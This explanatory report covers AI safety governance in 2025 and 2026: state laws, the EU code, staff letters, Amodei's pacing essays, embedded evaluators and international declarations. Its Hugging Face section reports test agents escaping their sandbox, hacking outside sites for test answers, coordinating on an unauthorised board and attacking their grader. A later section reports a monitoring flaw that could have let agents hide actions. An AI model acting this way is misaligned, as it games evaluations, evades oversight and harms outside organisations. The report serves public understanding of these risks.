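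California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

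The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information and recall models were due to start in August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign as of January 2026, but the Act still applies to it.

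| Subject | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish by February 2025 | Publish and follow | Give to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Report on a new model | Promised, with no date | Publish by the time of release | Give to the AI Office, normally before release |
| Outside testers | Explain their role, if any | Disclose how far they took part | Use them, with exceptions |
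| Risks that stay too high | Do not develop or deploy | No duty to stop | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The laws are strongest on dates and penalties, where the pledges were vaguest. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish its report by the day of release. Google might still have argued that the release was "experimental", because the law exempts models that a company shares mainly to develop or evaluate them. That would be hard to argue about a product open to the general public.

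The American laws don't include the promise to stop when the risk is too high. New York's legislature had passed a version that banned releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments removed the ban. The EU code keeps a form of the promise and lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The pledges and company frameworks probably influenced these laws. Anthropic says the principles behind the frameworks helped inform all three, and Williams and Freund, who do not work for the company, call the frameworks a foundation for the laws. The laws also require the same unusual document, with thresholds, safeguards and an account of who decides. The Seoul summit was not the only influence, however, because a California senator had introduced an earlier bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, three months before it. Newsom vetoed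 that bill in September 2024.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, but a court could strike them down or Congress could override them.

Companies have begun to keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its older voluntary policy remains in force and, according to the new framework, may define catastrophic risk differently. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, the state probably cannot punish the company for dropping it.

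## What followed when AI company staff and chiefs asked for a slower pace?

The Seoul commitments and the laws that followed leave each company to judge its own models and offer no way to slow the whole industry. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for one, and several chief executives then endorsed a slower pace. By early December OpenAI had shelved a model, Anthropic had postponed training its next one, and both had let outside evaluators in. But the companies had agreed on no joint limit, Congress had passed no law on the subject, and the best available measurement showed Anthropic's progress speeding up.

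Insiders know things that outsiders don't because they work with models the public has never seen, including those behind Anthropic's recent acceleration. Companies also need their labour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

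Insiders also have more to gain than most signatories. Many own shares in their employers, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Strict rules may hurt small competitors more than the large firm that asks for them.

### Two earlier staff letters

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. They wanted Google to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

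The protest almost certainly changed Google's decision. Gizmodo reported at the time that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. But the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them involved legal conduct. They wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from such agreements in May, after Vox reported that the company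 had threatened to take away their shares.

California's SB 53 met some of the other requests. Since January 2026, it has protected employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 already included whistleblower protections before the letter came out, so the signatories did not introduce the idea, though they may have strengthened the case for it.

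### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents exploit software flaws. For these tests, it had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's account, the agents found an unknown flaw in a server that stored copies of downloads, gained extra privileges on the network and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, might hold the answers to the test.

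Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Roughly 95% ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), which draws on METR's investigation, reports that about 700 took part in an attack.

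Hugging Face noticed an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The damage was small, but other companies soon found similar cases. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a case in August. In September, Google admitted that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

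### What the employees requested

The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not say what the tools should be. The statement came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but its organisers had probably started before then, since collecting a thousand names from rival companies takes time.

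Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior figures at Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories' personal comments show how little they had to agree on. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks the world is in "a deadly race" and must slow down. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

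Altman did not sign. In a podcast released the same day, he said the industry might have to pace development, but in a way that didn't feel like "regulatory capture" or collusion between companies (The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

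On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that he and others there did worry about this, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. That Friday, Altman said OpenAI was considering slowing down, preferably with the rest of the industry. The Business Times reported these events in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

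Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the next day, 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had shown how a large group could act together on goals nobody had given it. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that he did not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

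Amodei thinks that FLI's proposed pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believes that an extra year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
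- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, through tests before release and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, to a full pause. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre where AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one where it is answering questions about recipes. The newspaper also sees a conflict in asking the United States to slow down while using chip controls to widen its lead. China could read the plan as an attempt to keep it behind,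 as the state-run Global Times did.

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would not address Amodei's first concern, because an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

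### Did evaluators get employee-like access?

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Amodei proposed it. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to the company for three weeks from 21 July. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several flaws in the company's system for monitoring AI agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

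Anthropic began embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly. It also reports that a group of evaluators has published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the broadest access of any outsiders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations.

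| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Laptops, office space and tools close to those of the internal risk team | Anthropic cannot block a report but can remove narrow categories of information; METR may say so |
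| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | What each evaluation needs, including some unreleased models and training data | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information |

Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and study agreed questions, whereas an employee can follow up anything that looks wrong. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that the access Anthropic gives also falls short of an employee's, because the company has trade secrets to protect.

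Outside evaluators also depend on company staff who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). California's whistleblower law would probably not help them in such a case, because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

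### What the companies delayed

OpenAI's first delays followed the break-in directly. The company paused the testing while it better isolated its test environments. It also paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight.

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned product for safety reasons, but OpenAI attributed the decision to the model's test results rather than a wish to slow the industry. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

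Anthropic's delay was more closely tied to the call. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help with research on later models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which mocks the plan, reports that the company has also put new frontier releases on hold until it is better at detecting misuse.

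Google did not visibly slow down after Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

### Did progress slow?

METR's investigation at Anthropic, published on 5 November, measured the pace of AI development inside the company. It began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from the embedded evaluations, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR compared the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). After allowing for other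 uncertainties, METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own AI accounted for about 80% of it, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a piece for the career advice group 80,000 Hours. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years' progress in one year. In August it said it had not reached that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it now has, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

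These figures cannot show whether the September promises worked, because almost all of the measured year came before them, but they can be used to estimate how much a six-week delay would slow progress. If Anthropic were on course to make as much progress in the next 12 months as 1.9 years would have brought at the old rate, six weeks with no progress at all would reduce that to about 1.7 years. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers can keep improving existing models and methods while they wait. Amodei considers the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a company can lose its lead through a delay that does little to slow the field.

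### Washington's response

The federal government had begun to intervene before the employees wrote anything. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The government had also made Anthropic block foreign nationals from using two of its models, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. By August the White House had written a framework for the tests but not published it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

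Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask what its policy was. They warned that sudden restrictions on American models could drive customers to Chinese ones, and wanted Congress to create a predictable testing system. Their letter came six days after the employees' statement, but it was mainly about access to models, not the speed of research.

The September warnings had a more visible effect on Congress. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into the break-in and into allegations about AI's risks. Seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House then asked their leaders to take up AI oversight legislation "immediately". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the ten members cited dozens of existing bills and recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But Speaker Mike Johnson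 cancelled the last day of votes before a recess that ran through the midterm elections, and refused to hold an emergency session.

Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Yet on 29 September he hosted many of those leaders and signed the White House accord with six companies. The accord calls for the companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day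 of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more bluntly, as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

The outside evaluator is the only part of the accord that resembles Amodei's plan. He probably influenced it, since he had made the idea prominent 17 days earlier and then signed the accord. The four layers of control include no limit on the speed of development. The employees had asked for American support of international work on pacing, and the closest result was a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, announced that month.

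On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. By early November he had told reporters that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, opened an inquiry into AI companies. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times.

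Amodei's second essay asks Congress to make companies assess risks, submit to independent tests and accept embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait. The proposed law would also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The essay is much more specific than the July statement, and it is the first of these calls to quantify the limit it proposes on the pace of development.

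### Could companies legally agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

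The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures partial protection from antitrust law. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits, and members that register it face lower damages. But the act generally does not cover agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as an agreement to slow down would.

Companies can lobby together for a law with much less antitrust risk, because American courts protect joint appeals to government. If Congress then limited the pace of development, each company would simply have to obey the law and would need no agreement with its rivals. Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, since legislation takes time (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the waiver he requested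 as permission for competing companies to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need to show that the companies made an agreement. Similar statements on the same weekend are not normally enough to show this, particularly when Musk expected research to continue and Google kept releasing models.

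Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators or shelving a model, but those steps do not solve the problem the employees described, in which each company fears that its rivals will keep going. An exemption could solve that problem, but it might also give the largest firms cover to coordinate for profit. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

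### Capture and marketing

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is one answer to Trump's question about why companies would ask for it. Il Foglio applies a related idea, Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more. The newspaper suggests that Amodei plays both parts. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that large companies would write rules that shut out newcomers, and that Amodei does not explain who would restrain the officials in charge.

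Il Foglio's other article offers a way to test the charge, by looking at whom each step burdens. Embedded evaluators cost Anthropic money and reduce its secrecy and its freedom to manage itself, so its unilateral promise is credible. The later steps would bind its competitors too. Whom a speed limit would burden most depends on how it is written. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so a law written the same way would hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. A law that imposed the same audits on every developer would favour companies that could afford them.

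Amodei also thinks states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection might be expected to want the opposite, so his positions count against the strongest version of the charge of regulatory capture, though Congress could still pass a bill that departs from his principles.

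Criticism of the evaluators' independence is fairer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The connection is real, but METR later published the awkward finding that Anthropic's development had sped up while its chief executive called for restraint. Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic is a more direct conflict of interest, though the magazine overstates it by saying that Anthropic is paying the firm $1 billion. According to Tom's Guide, each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety over five years.

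The suspicion that these appeals were marketing rests mainly on their timing. Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the company raised a record $81 billion on 19 November. When he announced the training delay 11 days later, the shares rose 15.9% in a day. Other news may have contributed, but investors clearly did not punish the company for slowing down, so the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. The suspicion is hard to apply to Coxon, who gave up his job to accuse the company of recklessness. It is also less plausible for Altman than for Amodei, because Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until 2027, calling 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public.

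## What have governments themselves signed, and who has stayed out?

AI companies say they cannot slow down together without help from governments. By early December 2026, governments had written one binding treaty on AI, which only two of its signatories had ratified, and several non-binding declarations. None of these texts limits how fast companies may develop AI or how capable it may become. The United States and China have each signed some of them, but neither was among the first to sign the two declarations on frontier models in autumn 2026.

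### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries that ratify it must make sure public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

If a city in a country bound by the convention used an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, the country would have to identify the risks in advance and test the system where appropriate. It would also have to give anyone refused the benefit enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority. An independent body would have to oversee compliance.

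The rules for companies are looser than those for governments. A country can apply the same duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. Countries also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated decision-making, campaigned with other organisations for companies to have the same duties as governments and against a blanket exemption for national security.

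A third exception, which matters more for frontier AI, exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model far more powerful than any on the market without being covered by the convention. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test and affected outsiders, so a government might argue that the convention covers such tests, but it contains no specific provision on AI agents that escape.

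The convention contains a weak form of red line. Each country must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it makes the assessment itself and can conclude that no ban is needed. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, countries must report what they have done to a conference of all the members. The conference can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone, and a country can leave the convention on about three months' notice.

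The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU and 20 countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, as signatories. No EU member has signed separately. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and said it would apply the convention's duties to companies through its existing AI Act, so ratification changes little for firms there. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records a second ratification, by Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October. The Council of Europe's November list, copied late that month, shows no others.

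The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least two of the next three ratifications must come from countries that are. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. If those three ratifications had come in the second week of December 2026, the earliest date would have been 1 April 2027.

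According to the Council of Europe, work on this process began in 2019, more than three years before the pause letter, so none of the public calls can have started it.

### Paris and New Delhi

Many more governments signed the declarations of 2025 and early 2026 than the convention, partly because the declarations required much less. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, issued in Paris in February 2025, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments launched there. China, India and France signed it. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 countries, while other reports give 60 or 61, perhaps because some include the EU and the African Union Commission.

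The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit agreement for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back. A British government spokesperson, quoted in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said the text did not offer enough "practical clarity on global governance" or address harder questions about national security, but that Britain agreed with much of the rest.

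The United States did sign the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that 86 countries signed, and that India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* gives a total of 88, which includes international organisations. The declaration covers seven subjects, including job skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. On safety, it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and proposes a voluntary, shared collection of tools and benchmarks.

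Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated at the summit that the United States rejects global governance of AI. He could still sign the declaration because it imposes no rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, thought the declaration's wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the industry approved of it.

In June the United States offered its own text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity. Thirty-five countries signed it in Washington at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains (Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, argued that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*).

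Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica at that meeting. Less than three months later, the leaders of all three countries and the president of the European Commission signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier models. The positions are compatible, since a government can want both more chips and safety tests, but the overlap in signatories shows how little a government gives up by signing either text.

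### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The call that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026 makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
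- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The leaders call the testing "mandatory", but they address this request to companies and do not say that they will pass a law requiring it. The third request is the most ambitious, because an institution able to verify compliance would resemble the agencies that treaty drafters have proposed, but the leaders commit only to exploring it.

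The original signatories represented 20 countries and the European Commission. News reports have incorrectly put the number of countries at 22. The list has 22 names, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not on the list. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

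### The Paris Call

France did sign the next declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. President Emmanuel Macron organised the 9 November meeting that produced it, which about 50 people attended, many by video. The declaration gives companies and governments separate responsibilities.

ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, summarises the commitments. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks.

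Both sides promise a common method for evaluating models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would build on an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. A standard format would help even without government penalties, because each company now reports its tests in its own way and readers often cannot tell whether one model is more dangerous than another.

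Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the text that the Prime Minister of Canada released as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups also signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives the names from the prime minister's office.

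Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting but were not on that first list. Counting them makes nine governments, which probably explains the higher count that some reports give. Global News named Japan among the initial endorsers. Some reports mention seven companies because executives from seven took part. The call stayed open to new signatories, and Global Issues reports that 17 states and ten AI developers had signed by 20 November.

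The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended, but the EU had no official representative, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Of the six companies that had signed Trump's White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI were on the first Paris list. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)).

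### Bridgetown

Two weeks later, António Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers planned no negotiated text, so governments had nothing to sign. They expected about 150 participants, including an American diplomat and Chinese experts, and left military uses of AI off the agenda.

The main subject was the framework Guterres wants governments to develop for managing AI risks. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. At the summit, Guterres asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. He has also proposed a global fund to help countries gain expertise, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace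 safeguards* (2026).

Gill argues for such a modest framework because few countries can test a model or respond to an attack. He said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. If a treaty required every government to evaluate frontier models, most of its members could not comply.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

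Guterres's framework would operate alongside two existing UN bodies. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, carrying out a plan in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted the previous September. Neither can regulate anyone, and both deal only with non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Guterres proposed the names and the General Assembly confirmed them in February 2026, with the United States and one other country voting against. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report, which may inform policy but must not prescribe it. It has no right to inspect companies or demand their data. In September 2026 it warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The panel held its second in-person meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit (WAM's *Noura Al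 Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026)).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the co-chairs wrote a summary of the discussion. The second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Unlike most AI summits, the Dialogue gives small countries a place to speak, but its participants do not vote on rules.

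Canada and France proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, in 2018, well before the calls of 2023. Von der Leyen made the comparison again in the 2023 speech in which she quoted the extinction statement, so that statement may have helped promote the idea.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). Xinhua also paraphrased him as saying the country would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead "safely and responsibly". His objection to international control leaves room for American rules and for deals with individual countries.

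The next day the UN Security Council held a briefing on AI and international security. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The head of the company whose agents carried out the July break-in and the head of its best-known victim were making much the same request. Security Council resolutions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, and after Trump's speech a binding resolution on frontier AI had no realistic chance.

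China presents itself as the supporter of international governance. It signed the Paris statement in 2025 and the New Delhi declaration, and it wants the UN to be the main forum for AI rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. Chinese officials stress developing countries' access to AI and object to export controls, which restrict China's own supply of advanced chips. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, describes China and the United States as moving further apart.

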